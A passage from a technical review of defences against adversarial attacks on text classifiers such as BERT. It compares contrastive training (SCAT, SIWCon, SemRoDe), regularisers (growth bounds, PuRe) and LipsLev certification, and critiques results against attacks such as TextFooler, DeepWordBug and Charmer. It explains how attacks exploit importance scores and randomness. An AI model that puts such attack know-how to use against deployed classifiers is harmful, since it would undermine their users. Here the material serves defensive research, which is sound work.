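Standard adversarial training kept between 44% and 45% accuracy against each of the three gradient-based attacks. The Max-Mahalanobis model without adversarial training kept 89.48% accuracy against PGD with cross-entropy, so a researcher who ran only that attack would have thought it highly robust. But changing the attack's loss reduced its accuracy to zero. Vanishing gradients probably explain the difference, although Croce and Hein demonstrated that effect on another model.

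The prototype conformity model failed for a partly different reason. The original tests had used PGD with ten steps of fixed size. PGD with the same cross-entropy loss, but more steps and better step sizes, cut the model's accuracy to 8.16%. The model had passed the three checks for gradient masking, but this did not mean that the original attacks had come close to the worst case.

Croce and Hein tested the Max-Mahalanobis loss with and without adversarial training, and the model that kept 43.48% accuracy under attack evidently had it. Standard adversarial training alone kept 44.04%, so the extra loss brought no visible benefit, but the comparison isn't exact because the Max-Mahalanobis model was much smaller. Nobody tested the same small network with adversarial training and ordinary cross-entropy. It is also unclear whether the prototype conformity model had adversarial training. Its originally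 reported 32.32% is closer to the results Mustafa and colleagues gave without adversarial training.

### From images to characters

The traffic results may be unreliable for the same reason as the image results. They rely on FGSM and ten-step PGD, and the margin softmax rewards large scores, which can make gradients vanish. The new loss's 52% under PGD could therefore drop sharply under a better attack. The adversarially trained model's 47.2% could drop too, but on images standard adversarial training lost only 3 points under AutoAttack, while the two related losses lost more than 30.

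The character results are harder to judge by analogy. DeepWordBug uses gradients only in the gradient column, so gradient masking cannot explain the gains under replace-1. Under Square Attack, the closest equivalent on images, models trained with either of the two related losses classified about a third of images correctly, compared with 53.10% for standard adversarial training. So these losses may offer some protection against an attacker who sees only the model's outputs, but on images adversarial training offered more.

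Very confident models can also make DeepWordBug's importance scores unreliable, even though the attack doesn't use gradients. Suppose the correct class's logit is 20 higher than that of its only rival. Removing one character cuts the lead to 18, and removing another instead cuts it to 15. The second character matters more, but all three probabilities are above 99.9999%. In single-precision arithmetic, the probabilities for leads of 20 and 18 both round to exactly 1, so the first character gets an importance score of zero. If most characters score zero, the attack picks its positions almost arbitrarily.

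This might explain why chosen positions did less damage than random ones on DBPedia, though Hassanin and colleagues published no data on the model's confidence that would confirm it. An attacker with the raw scores could avoid the problem by measuring the lead directly. An attacker who receives only rounded probabilities could not, so the defence would work against that attacker but not against someone who obtained the model.

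Charmer, the attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, would be a stronger test because it searches again after every edit. It needed fewer than four edits on average against BERT on AG News, whereas DeepWordBug could make up to 30. The text experiments also included no adversarially trained model, so even reliable scores would not have shown which defence works better against character edits.

No later study seems to have retested Hassanin and colleagues' loss. At least one newer defence for images, described in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness through Multi-Objective Representation Learning*, was designed to combine adversarial training with a contrastive loss, which draws together the features of unaltered and attacked images of the same class. The attacked images provide direct information about where a permitted change can move an example, which the losses based on centres lack.

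## Contrastive pairs in text classifiers

Hassanin and colleagues' loss compares each example with the class centres, whereas most contrastive methods for text compare sentences with one another. These methods make a second version of each sentence, called the positive, and train the model to give both versions similar representations that differ from those of the other sentences in the batch. The loss is usually InfoNCE or something close to it.

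Some of these methods delete or replace words without searching for damaging changes, so they are not adversarial training. Others use an attack to make the second version of the text, so they are adversarial training with an extra loss term.

### Pairing a sentence with its perturbed embeddings

Pan, Hang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training*, added a contrastive loss to embedding-space adversarial training. They fine-tuned large versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a later model with much the same design. For each batch, one FGSM step finds a small shift of the embeddings that should raise the loss. The model then reads the same sentences with the shifted embeddings, and the two representations of a sentence form a positive pair. A batch of 32 sentences gives 64 representations, so each one has a single positive and 62 negatives. The total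 loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{perturbed}}\right) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$$

The first two terms are ordinary classification losses on the clean and perturbed sentences. The weight λ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. (The paper's formula for the shift has a minus sign that would lower the loss instead of raising it, which is probably a misprint.)

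The shift applies to the embedding matrix, the table in which the model looks up each token's vector. A word therefore moves in the same way in every sentence that contains it, and the shift may not be the worst one for any single sentence. Shifting the matrix still gave slightly better results than perturbing each sentence separately.

The contrastive term does not use the labels, so in a batch of film reviews, about half the sentences it pushes away from a positive review are also positive. The term can train the model to recognise a sentence despite noise, but only the classification losses bring sentences of the same class together.

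Pan and colleagues measured performance on unaltered text. They used seven tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark of language understanding, and three datasets in which the model must work out what a customer or user is asking for. The table gives RoBERTa's average scores. The difficult requests are those worded least like the training examples.

| Training | GLUE | Difficult requests |
|---|---|---|
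| Ordinary | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Embedding noise | 88.9 | 88.8 |
| Embedding noise and contrast | 89.4 | 90.1 |

The contrastive term added 0.5 points on GLUE and 1.3 on the difficult requests. With both additions and half the training data, the model reached 94.5% on the full sets of requests, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training on all the data.

Some of the 0.5-point gain from the contrastive term may come from more extensive tuning. Pan and colleagues tried four noise sizes for adversarial training alone, but 120 combinations of settings with the contrastive term (four noise sizes, six temperatures and five values of λ). The GLUE scores come from the development sets, which researchers normally use to choose such settings, and the best of 120 attempts will tend to look better than the best of four.

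None of their tests includes an attack. The requests with unfamiliar wording are a useful test of generalisation, but they were not chosen to make the model fail. Embedding noise often improves clean accuracy without giving much protection against real edits, so the results do not show whether the contrastive term makes a classifier more robust.

Rim, Heo and Choi (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Contrastive Learning in NLP*, apply a similar method to next-word prediction and translation rather than classification. They perturb the embedding of one randomly chosen word in each sentence. The positive pair is the model's representations of that word with and without the perturbation, and the negatives are a random sample from the batch. The next table gives perplexity on two standard test sets, where lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

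| Training | WikiText-103 | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.42 | 36.13 |
| Embedding noise | 21.67 | 36.46 |
| Noise and contrast, 5 negatives | 22.59 | 32.89 |
| Noise and contrast, 10 negatives | 21.67 | 29.08 |
| Noise and contrast, 20 negatives | 20.61 | 36.85 |

The contrastive term helped a good deal in some settings and not at all in others. On Penn Treebank, increasing the number of negatives from 10 to 20 removed the whole gain. Rim and colleagues suggest that a small dataset offers fewer distinct words, so a larger sample includes more unsuitable negatives. On WikiText-103, the validation and test results with 10 negatives are identical to those without contrast, which may be a copying error.

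In translation, the average BLEU score over four language directions rose from 31.2 with ordinary training to 31.6 with embedding noise. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better. Adding contrast with 5 negatives gave an average of 31.9, while 20 negatives gave 31.4.

Rim and colleagues' evidence for robustness is mainly examples. They shifted the embedding of one word near the end of a sentence and let the model continue. In one example, the ordinary model produced "a starring join television" and the contrastive model produced "a starring support role". The continued sentences had an average perplexity of 8.77 for the contrastive model, 13% lower than the ordinary model's 10.12. But the contrastive model was already up to 8% better on unaltered WikiText-103 and up to 20% better on Penn Treebank, so the gap may have little to do with the perturbation. An attacker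 also couldn't send the perturbed embeddings as text.

### SCAT: attacked copies without labels

In *SCAT*, Wu and Yeung (2023) replaced real words and measured the effect on robustness. They aimed to train a robust model on unlabelled data. Ordinary attacks need labels because they look for changes that make the model's answer wrong.

SCAT makes two copies of each text and replaces about 30% of the words in each with random words. It computes the contrastive loss between the two copies, then the gradient of that loss for every word in one of them. To make a third copy, it replaces the words with the largest gradients, again 30% of the text. For each of these words, it uses BERT to generate up to 48 replacements, removes antonyms with the help of a dictionary, and picks one of the rest at random. The contrastive loss then pulls all three copies together and pushes other texts away.

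The attack chooses where to edit but does not check that the replacement raises the loss, which makes it fast but weak. It lowered an ordinary BERT model's accuracy on AG News from 95.3% to 85.0%, whereas TextFooler, which tests its replacements, lowered it to 16.6%.

After this training, Wu and Yeung froze the model and trained a single classification layer on top of it on labelled data. They tested the classifier on 1,000 news items against TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words. The last column gives results when BERT-Attack is not allowed to swap a word for its opposite. All figures are percentages.

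| Training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, no opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 16.6 | 19.8 | 41.7 |
| Ordinary, with attacked examples | 94.3–94.7 | 29.0 | 29.8 | 51.8 |
| Contrast, two random copies | 92.5 | 38.1 | 36.8 | 52.2 |
| Contrast, three random copies | 92.7 | 44.4 | 41.9 | 55.9 |
| SCAT with random targets | 92.1 | 41.5 | 37.5 | 61.9 |
| SCAT | 92.2 | 45.1 | 31.7 | 58.7 |

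The contrastive models were more robust than the model trained on attacked examples, even though those examples came from the same attack used in the test. But the contrastive models were two or three points less accurate on unaltered text.

Most of SCAT's gain did not depend on its attack. Replacing the attacked copy with a third random one lowered the score against TextFooler by 0.7 points, less than the variation between training runs. Against BERT-Attack, the version with random copies scored 10 points higher when opposites were allowed and 3 points lower when they weren't. Choosing the targets by gradient helped against TextFooler but not against BERT-Attack.

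The attack mattered more when the network started with random weights instead of BERT's. Three random copies then gave 19.7% against TextFooler, and SCAT gave 25.4%. This may be because BERT's training on filling in hidden words has already taught it to cope with plausible substitutions, while a new network has to learn this from the attacked copies.

The choice of random words mattered. When Wu and Yeung made both copies with synonyms instead, BERT's robust accuracy against TextFooler jumped to 63.4%, but against BERT-Attack it was only 18.6%, or 30.2% without opposites, both lower than with ordinary training. TextFooler also draws its replacements from a synonym list, so the model had apparently learnt to resist replacements from that kind of list rather than attacks in general.

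### The frozen encoder

Freezing the model greatly affects SCAT's results. When Wu and Yeung fine-tuned the whole model on labelled news instead of training only the last layer, clean accuracy recovered to 95.4%, but robust accuracy against TextFooler fell from 43.8% to 21.5% in the run they tested. Against BERT-Attack it fell to 9.7%, about half that of an ordinary BERT model. The drop was smaller on DBPedia, where the fine-tuned model scored 36.7% against TextFooler, compared with 48.5% for the frozen model and 20.1% for an ordinarily trained one.

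Wu and Yeung suggest that fine-tuning overwrites the robust parameters to fit the clean examples. They fine-tuned for up to 50 epochs, whereas Pan and colleagues used three to five, so a shorter run might preserve more robustness. Mixing the contrastive loss into fine-tuning might also help.

The table compares frozen contrastive models with fully fine-tuned ordinary models. It has no row for a frozen ordinary BERT model with a newly trained classification layer, so it is unclear how much of the jump from 16.6% to 38.1% comes from contrastive training and how much from freezing the encoder. Comparisons among the contrastive models are more reliable because all of them were frozen.

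### SIWCon: making words matter equally

Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Similarizing the Influence of Words with Contrastive Learning*, kept the contrastive loss during ordinary supervised training, so there is no later stage in which the robust features could be lost. Common attacks such as TextFooler rank the words of a text by their influence on the model's answer and change the most influential ones first. The paper's method, SIWCon, aims to give every word a similar, small influence, so that each change should do less damage.

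For each sentence *x*, SIWCon ranks the words by the size of the gradient of the correct class's score. It makes one copy, *u*, by deleting some of the top 40% of words at random, and another, *v*, by deleting some of the bottom 40%. With S(a, b) standing for the exponential of the cosine similarity divided by the temperature, the loss for sentence *i* is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{S(u_i, v_i) + S(x_i, u_i) + S(x_i, v_i)}{\sum_j S(x_i, x_j) + \sum_{j \ne i}\left[S(x_i, u_j) + S(x_i, v_j)\right]}$$

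The first term in the numerator pulls together the representations of two copies of the sentence, one missing important words and the other missing unimportant ones. The other two terms pull each copy towards the full sentence. For "I really like this great movie", the copy without "great" and the copy without "this" should end up close to each other and to the original.

SIWCon starts as an attack does, by finding the words that matter most, but then deletes them instead of searching for harmful replacements. Zhan and colleagues say the method needs no labels, yet their formula for ranking the words uses the correct class.

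They compared it with training on attacked examples, using three kinds of model (an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT) on three sets of film reviews. They made the attacked examples by running the test attack on 10% of the training data. The table shows average robust accuracy over the nine combinations of model and dataset, calculated from their results.

| Training | DeepWordBug (character edits) | TextFooler (word swaps) |
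|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.2% | 4.5% |
| SIWCon | 24.7% | 11.0% |
| Attacked examples | 52.3% | 15.0% |
| Attacked examples and SIWCon | 61.6% | 20.6% |

Training on attacked examples gave more protection than SIWCon in 15 of the 18 comparisons, but those examples came from the same attack used in the test, an advantage SIWCon did not have. Adding SIWCon's contrastive term to training on attacked examples raised robust accuracy in all 18 cases. Clean accuracy changed little, and SIWCon without attacked examples never lowered it by more than 1.8 points.

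SIWCon raised BERT's robust accuracy against DeepWordBug from 9.67% to 60.33% on the MR reviews, which looks surprisingly good because the gains on the other two datasets were only 7 and 10 points. The contrastive term is also very weak in the BERT settings. Its weight is 0.005, and the temperature is 1.5, at which a perfect match counts for less than four times as much as a complete mismatch. The term could still matter late in training, when the classification loss has little left to correct, but that doesn't explain why one dataset benefited so much more. The figures are averages of five runs, so a single lucky run is an unlikely explanation.

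Zhan and colleagues also tried deleting words at random for BERT on MR, which isolates the effect of ranking the words.

| Training | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.67% | 8.33% |
| Contrast with random deletion | 38.67% | 22.34% |
| SIWCon | 60.33% | 30.67% |

Random deletion produced about 60% of the gain. The ranking therefore contributes a substantial part, more than SCAT's choice of targets did for BERT.

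The model also became less sensitive to the deletion of important words, as intended. Deleting the most important words lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.064 in BERT, but by 0.030 in the model tested against DeepWordBug. The effect of deleting unimportant words fell only slightly, from 0.018 to 0.015.

Robustness can improve even when no word becomes less influential. When Zhan and colleagues combined SIWCon with attacked examples to train the convolutional network on IMDB, important words kept about the same influence and the influence of unimportant words doubled. Accuracy under DeepWordBug attacks still rose from 33% to about 46%.

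### Character edits and the choice of attack

The DeepWordBug results are these experiments' best evidence on character edits. Zhan and colleagues designed SIWCon against word swaps, yet it helped more against this attack, at least in percentage points, probably because a misspelling often has much the same effect as deleting the word. The LSTM and the convolutional network take whole words as input and usually cannot recognise an altered one, while BERT breaks it into unfamiliar pieces. A model that has learnt to classify text with some words missing should be more robust in both cases.

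Training on real misspellings nevertheless gave an average robust accuracy of 52.3%, about twice the 24.7% from SIWCon on its own. In Cohen and colleagues' later experiments, real misspellings also protected models much better than embedding noise did. Zhan and colleagues suggest a version of SIWCon that deletes characters instead of words, which would be closer to an attacker's edits. LEAF already aligns misspelt captions with their originals, though without negatives.

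The choice of attacks in the tests may also make SIWCon look stronger than it is. DeepWordBug and TextFooler use importance scores to decide where to edit, and SIWCon trains the model to make such scores more even. The attacks may therefore edit the wrong words and miss damaging edits elsewhere in the text. PWWS, one of three further attacks that Zhan and colleagues tried, also relies on importance scores.

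Charmer would be a better test here too, because it repeats its search after every edit. If SIWCon's advantage persisted under such an attack, the model would have fewer weak points, while a smaller advantage would mean that the defence mainly confuses the word ranking. This matters less for training on attacked examples, which does not target the ranking, but that defence also needs testing against attacks not used in training.

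### SemRoDe: aligning groups instead of pairs

Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, use attacked text but do not pair each attacked sentence with its original. They found that the model's representations of attacked reviews formed clusters separate from those of clean reviews, and that the classifier handled them badly because it had learnt from clean reviews. SemRoDe adds a penalty for the distance between the two groups and does not use negative examples to push representations apart.

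The measure that worked best was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarities within the groups with similarities between them. If *k* is a similarity score between 0 and 1, *c* and *c′* are clean representations, and *a* and *a′* are attacked ones, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{mean}\,k(c, c') + \text{mean}\,k(a, a') - 2\,\text{mean}\,k(c, a)$$

Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 inside each group and 0.2 between them. The result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. When the groups mix completely, the similarity between them also reaches 0.6, and the result is zero.

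A distance of zero does not guarantee correct answers, however. If every attacked positive review lands among the clean negative ones, and vice versa, the attacked and clean reviews overlap perfectly but the model gets every attacked review wrong. Formento and colleagues acknowledge that their distance ignores classes and could match the wrong classes. A contrastive loss with pairs avoids this because it pulls each attacked review towards its own original.

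The researchers attacked 10% of the training reviews once, before training, and then fine-tuned BERT with the extra penalty. Robust accuracy on MR against TextFooler rose from 13.8% to 39.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.0% to 85.8%. With RoBERTa, robust accuracy rose from 12.0% to 54.8%.

The protection also carried over to other word-swap attacks. A BERT model trained on examples from BERT-Attack scored 40.0% against TextFooler, slightly higher than the model trained on TextFooler's own examples. SCAT's synonym copies transferred much less well, helping against one attack and hurting against another. All the attacks swapped words, so the experiment did not test protection against character edits. Formento and colleagues expect no protection against perturbed embeddings, which the model never sees in training.

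The choice of distance measure greatly affects robustness. The table gives BERT's robust accuracy against TextFooler under four measures, using the same attacked examples.

| Distance between clean and attacked reviews | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 13.8% |
| Euclidean distance | 8.0% |
| CORAL (compares how features vary together) | 21.0% |
| Optimal transport (cost of moving one group onto the other) | 28.6% |
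| MMD | 39.0% |

The model did worse with the Euclidean penalty than with no penalty, so bringing the two kinds of representation closer is not enough. Optimal transport was unstable and worked only in a narrow range of settings. Formento and colleagues suggest that MMD may suit small batches better because it aligns simpler statistics.

SemRoDe took about 3.4 times as long as ordinary training, including the time for the attack. FreeLB++, an embedding-space method that takes several gradient steps for each batch, took almost 13 times as long and reached only 16.4% against TextFooler.

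### One dataset, two sets of results

SIWCon and SemRoDe both tested BERT on the MR reviews against TextFooler attacks. SCAT used other datasets, and neither Pan and colleagues nor Rim and colleagues ran a comparable attack.

| Study | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Ordinary | 86.12% | 8.33% |
| Zhan and colleagues | SIWCon | 84.31% | 30.67% |
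| Zhan and colleagues | Attacked examples | 84.80% | 34.67% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Attacked examples and SIWCon | 84.90% | 40.00% |
| Formento and colleagues | Ordinary | 86.0% | 13.8% |
| Formento and colleagues | Attacked examples, added to the data | 85.6% | 11.8% |
| Formento and colleagues | Attacked examples, with their own loss term | 86.8% | 18.4% |
| Formento and colleagues | SemRoDe | 85.8% | 39.0% |

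SemRoDe's reported results are about as good as those of SIWCon combined with attacked examples, and better than those of SIWCon alone, but the two studies are hard to compare because their baseline results differ. In both, the researchers trained BERT on TextFooler examples made from 10% of the training reviews. Zhan and colleagues gained 26 points this way. Formento and colleagues lost 2 points when they mixed the examples into the data and gained less than 5 when they gave them a separate loss term.

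That disagreement is larger than the difference between the defences, so the table doesn't show which is better. TextFooler has adjustable limits on how similar the altered text must be, and Formento and colleagues allowed 50 candidate replacements for each word. Different limits or lengths of training could explain the disagreement. In Altinisik and colleagues' tests on the same reviews, training on word swaps lowered average attack success by only 5 or 6 points, which is closer to the weaker baseline.

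How large each method's gain appears depends on the baseline. SemRoDe beats the better of its two baselines trained on attacked examples by about 21 points. If that baseline had scored 34.67%, as it did in the other study, the lead would have been about 4 points. A proper comparison would require training both methods with the same code and attacking them with the same settings.

### Contrast or exposure to altered text?

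Every method that gained robustness also trained the model on altered text, which alone can improve robustness, as random character edits did in the LEAF experiments. A fair test of the contrastive term therefore has to keep the altered text the same and change only the loss.

Only some of the experiments separate the effect of aligning representations from that of training on adversarial examples. SemRoDe's comparison is the clearest. The model with a separate loss term saw the same kind of TextFooler examples and learnt their labels, yet reached 18.4% under attack instead of 39.0%. On that evidence, aligning the representations contributed far more than the attacked examples did. The ablation by Pan and colleagues is equally well controlled, but its gains of 0.5 and 1.3 points are in performance on clean inputs.

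Neither SCAT nor SIWCon was compared with a model trained on the same randomly replaced or shortened texts with an ordinary classification loss, so some of their robustness may come from the extra variety in the training texts. The comparison would be easy to run, because a review usually keeps its label when a few words are deleted. Zhan and colleagues showed that SIWCon adds protection on top of training on attacked examples, but the SIWCon model also trained on the shortened copies, so the extra variety may explain some of that gain too.

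These comparisons also used a weak form of adversarial training. Zhan and colleagues generated attacked examples from only a tenth of the data, as did Formento and colleagues, who made no new ones as the model changed. SCAT attacks the current model, but with random replacement words. None of the studies compares a contrastive loss with adversarial training that uses a strong search and generates new examples for every batch. Their results therefore show that a contrastive loss can improve on training with a small, fixed set of attacked texts, but not whether it can replace the stronger method.

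## Regularisers that need neither attacks nor pairs

Adversarial training needs an attack, and contrastive methods for text need a second version of each sentence. Some newer defences train the model only on the original texts and aim to make it less sensitive to input changes in general.

### Growth bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, penalise a network whose output can change steeply. For a layer F that turns a list of numbers x into another list, a growth bound matrix M satisfies

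$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le M_{ij} \quad \text{for every permitted } x$$

Each entry M_ij limits how steeply output *i* can change with input *j*. If the inputs change by δ, output *i* can move by at most the sum of M_ij|δ_j| over all *j*. Suppose an output depends on two inputs, with entries of 0.5 and 2. Changing the inputs by 0.2 and 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3.

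Training adds up all the entries and includes the sum in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}$$

The weight β balances classifying the training texts correctly (the cross-entropy term) against keeping the slopes small. In a convolutional network, each entry is the size of the largest weight that can connect an input number to an output number, so the penalty resembles an ordinary penalty on large weights. An LSTM's slopes depend on its input, so an algorithm has to work out the steepest value each slope could take.

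The table shows results for a bidirectional LSTM on film reviews (IMDB) and question topics (Yahoo). Each figure under attack is the lowest from three synonym-swapping attacks. ATFL trains on synonym swaps chosen with gradients, and ASCC trains on perturbed embeddings in the region between a word and its synonyms. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the box method for certification.

| Training | Clean, IMDB | Under attack, IMDB | Clean, Yahoo | Under attack, Yahoo |
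|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% | 74.7% | 6.5% |
| IBP | 77.6% | 67.5% | 54.3% | 47.0% |
| ATFL | 85.1% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 60.3% |
| ASCC | 84.3% | 74.2% | 70.7% | 61.7% |
| Growth bound | 89.6% | 76.8% | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The growth bound model was more accurate under attack than both kinds of adversarial training, by 2.6 points on IMDB and 5.3 on Yahoo, and lost little or no clean accuracy. Two of the three attacks keep a population of altered texts and improve it over many rounds, so the result doesn't depend only on attacks that rank the words once. Training took 25 seconds per epoch on IMDB, compared with almost five minutes for IBP, but the paper doesn't include times for adversarial training.

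The advantage was smaller with a convolutional network on IMDB, where the lowest score was 76.3%, compared with 75.9% for IBP, a difference of about four of the 1,000 test reviews. S4, a newer kind of model for long sequences, kept only 42.6–52.6% accuracy under attack.

Bouri and Saoud also report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, about 16.7 points above IBP. These figures match the accuracies they measured under one of the attacks (84.3% and 67.6%), so they are not guarantees. The matrix does not guarantee the robustness of the whole classifier either. In the LSTM it covers only the last reading step in each direction, although an attacker can swap a word anywhere. The matrix also leaves out the final layer, which turns features into class scores. If all the features of a convolutional network were halved and the weights of its final layer doubled, every entry of the matrix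 would halve, but the network would give exactly the same answers.

The highest score is for BERT, which kept 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler on 500 IMDB reviews, compared with 92.1% on clean text. FreeLB++, the best of the embedding-space adversarial training methods in the comparison, kept 45.3%. However, the growth bound model used a frozen BERT with a smaller network on top, and the penalty applied only to the smaller network, so the loss does not limit how far a synonym moves BERT's own output. Freezing may account for much of the gain, since it also mattered a great deal in the SCAT experiments. The published comparison does not appear to include an ordinarily trained network on top of the same frozen BERT, which would have settled this.

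### Removing the dominant direction

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, leave the loss alone and add a step to the model. A language model's last layer produces a vector for each token. Their method, PuRe, stacks these vectors into a matrix X and finds the direction v₁ in which they are largest overall, using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of splitting a matrix into components. It then subtracts the part of each vector that lies in that direction:

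$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^\top$$

Suppose a text has two tokens with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). The dominant direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which keeps the difference between the tokens but not the part they share. These new vectors average to zero, so a model that only averaged them would lose the difference as well. PuRe combines the vectors through an attention step, which has no trainable parameters, before averaging them.

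PuRe recomputes the direction for each text, during both training and inference. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the rest of the model to work without the removed component.

The vectors of very common words tend to align with the dominant direction. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that attackers exploit such directions, and that a model whose vectors spread more evenly has fewer weak spots. PuRe does not limit how far an edit can move the remaining vectors, and an edit can also change which direction is dominant.

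The next table shows BERT's accuracy on SST-2. TextBugger edits both characters and words, while the other attacks swap words. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT are forms of embedding-space adversarial training.

| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.09% | 6.32% | 30.37% | 13.78% |
| PGD | 91.21% | 12.63% | 36.57% | 22.30% |
| FreeLB | 92.15% | 10.76% | 36.63% | 20.92% |
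| TAVAT | 90.50% | 12.19% | 36.13% | 24.00% |
| Removal only | 91.71% | 10.27% | 35.15% | 16.75% |
| Attention step only | 91.98% | 16.09% | 40.20% | 21.75% |
| PuRe (both) | 90.88% | 30.37% | 47.17% | 36.02% |

PuRe's accuracy under TextFooler was more than twice PGD's, though PuRe lowered clean accuracy by about a point. Across six datasets and three attacks, it had the highest accuracy under attack in 15 of 18 cases. It also did better than training on real edits, even when the researchers added four attacked copies of each training sentence. However, they made those copies before training instead of attacking the model as it trained.

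Removing the dominant direction does not explain most of this gain, since on its own it raised accuracy under TextFooler by only 4 points and did worse than PGD. The attention step alone did better than PGD against two of the three attacks. The two parts work well only together, perhaps because the removal discards much of what simple averaging would keep.

Randomness also contributes to PuRe's robustness, because PuRe finds the dominant direction with a fast approximate method that starts from random numbers. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.37% to 24.49% on SST-2 and from 17.22% to 3.86% on MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The latter is close to the undefended model's 2.32%. All three attacks choose edits by comparing the model's outputs, so random variation between queries can mislead them. An attacker could average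 several queries to reduce this variation, but Wang and colleagues tested only standard attacks with default settings.

On the MR film reviews, PuRe raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 5.35% to 25.89%. That gain of about 21 points is similar to SIWCon's 22 and a little below SemRoDe's 25, though the three studies started from different baselines. Training with PuRe on MRPC took 1.2 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 3.3 times for PGD.

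The method worked less well on Qwen2.5, a more recent model that generates text. Removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.66% to 9.06% and did not help against the other attacks. Removing three raised it to 13.18%, but clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower than with ordinary training. Removing five added little more robustness and lowered clean accuracy by nearly 6 points. All the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger ones would benefit.

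### Bounding the effect of one edit

A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. For a character-level classifier, the useful unit is one edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues built such a limit into a convolutional network with a method called LipsLev.

They find a limit for each layer and multiply the limits together. This requires a distance that works between layers, where the text is a sequence of vectors, so they use one modelled on edit distance. Replacing a vector adds the size of the difference between the old and new vectors to the distance, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its size.

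The table lists the factor each part of the network contributes, with invented values for a filter that reads three characters at a time.

| Part of the network | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Largest vector, or largest difference between two, if greater | 2.0 |
| Convolution | Sum of the sizes of the filter's weight matrices, one per position | 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2 |
| Setting negative values to zero, then summing over the text | 1 | 1.0 |
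| Scores of two classes | Size of the difference between their weight vectors | 0.5 |

The convolution's factor is a sum because each character appears in three neighbouring windows, in a different position each time. Multiplying the factors gives G = 2.0 × 1.2 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 1.2, the most that one edit should change the margin between the two classes. The certified number of edits is the margin divided by G, rounded down. If the correct class leads by 3.0, then 3.0 / 1.2 = 2.5, which rounds down to two edits. Two edits can reduce the lead to 0.6 at worst, while a third could reduce it to −0.6.

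With more than two classes, the method repeats the calculation for each rival and takes the lowest result, because the closest rival may not be the one an attacker can reach most easily. For example, if another class is further behind, by 4.0, but has a G of 2.5, then 4.0 / 2.5 = 1.6, and the method certifies only one edit for this text.

Ordinary training makes G too large for certification to be useful. On SST-2, an ordinarily trained network had 87.2% clean accuracy, but its G was 129 and the method could not certify any texts. LipsLev therefore divides each layer by that layer's factor during training, which keeps G at or below 1. This also prevents the network from increasing its certified margins by scaling up its scores, which was possible with Hassanin and colleagues' margin loss.

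### What the method certifies

For one edit, the table compares the certified results with exact ones, found by trying every possible edit (up to 85,686 for a text in AG News). Two edits produce too many texts to try, so the table gives accuracy under the Charmer attack instead. Each row uses one of three vector norms.

| Dataset | Clean | Exact, one edit | Certified, one edit | Charmer, two edits | Certified, two edits |
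|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |

Except on Fake-News, the method certifies well under two-thirds of the texts that withstand one edit. Multiplying the layers' factors assumes that one edit can have its worst effect in every layer at once, which rarely happens. The Fake-News row covers only 50 articles, but a test on 1,000 gave similar results, with 88.93% certified at one edit, 75.97% at two and 4.27% at ten.

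The calculation needs only one pass through the network, which takes about a hundredth of a second or less for a news item, whereas trying every edit takes 15 to 29 seconds. IBP is as slow as trying every edit. It certified less than LipsLev on AG News (29.10%) but almost twice as much on IMDB (61.50%).

LipsLev's clean accuracy on SST-2 was about 20 points below the 86–89% that ordinary training of the same kind of network reached. Deeper networks had lower clean and certified accuracy. The method also does not extend to BERT or other transformers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant and usually split text into tokens.

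Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not train a network adversarially for comparison. Their results therefore show what LipsLev can certify, but not whether it makes a character-level classifier more robust than adversarial training would.

### A gap for insertions and deletions

The bound is sound for substitutions but can fail for insertions, as in the following small example. The letter "a" has the value 1 and "b" has the value −1, and a filter reads 12 letters with weights alternating between 1 and −1. The absolute values of the weights add up to 12 and the letter values differ by at most 2, so with a factor of 1 for the final layer, the bound gives a maximum change of 24 in the score for one edit.

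Inserting either letter after an "a" in the middle of a long text of the form "ababab" lowers the score by 30. Before the insertion, 11 windows span that point, and six of them match the filter perfectly and contribute 12 each, or 72 in total. The insertion puts the letters on its two sides out of step, so the 12 windows that contain the new letter contribute only 42 in total.

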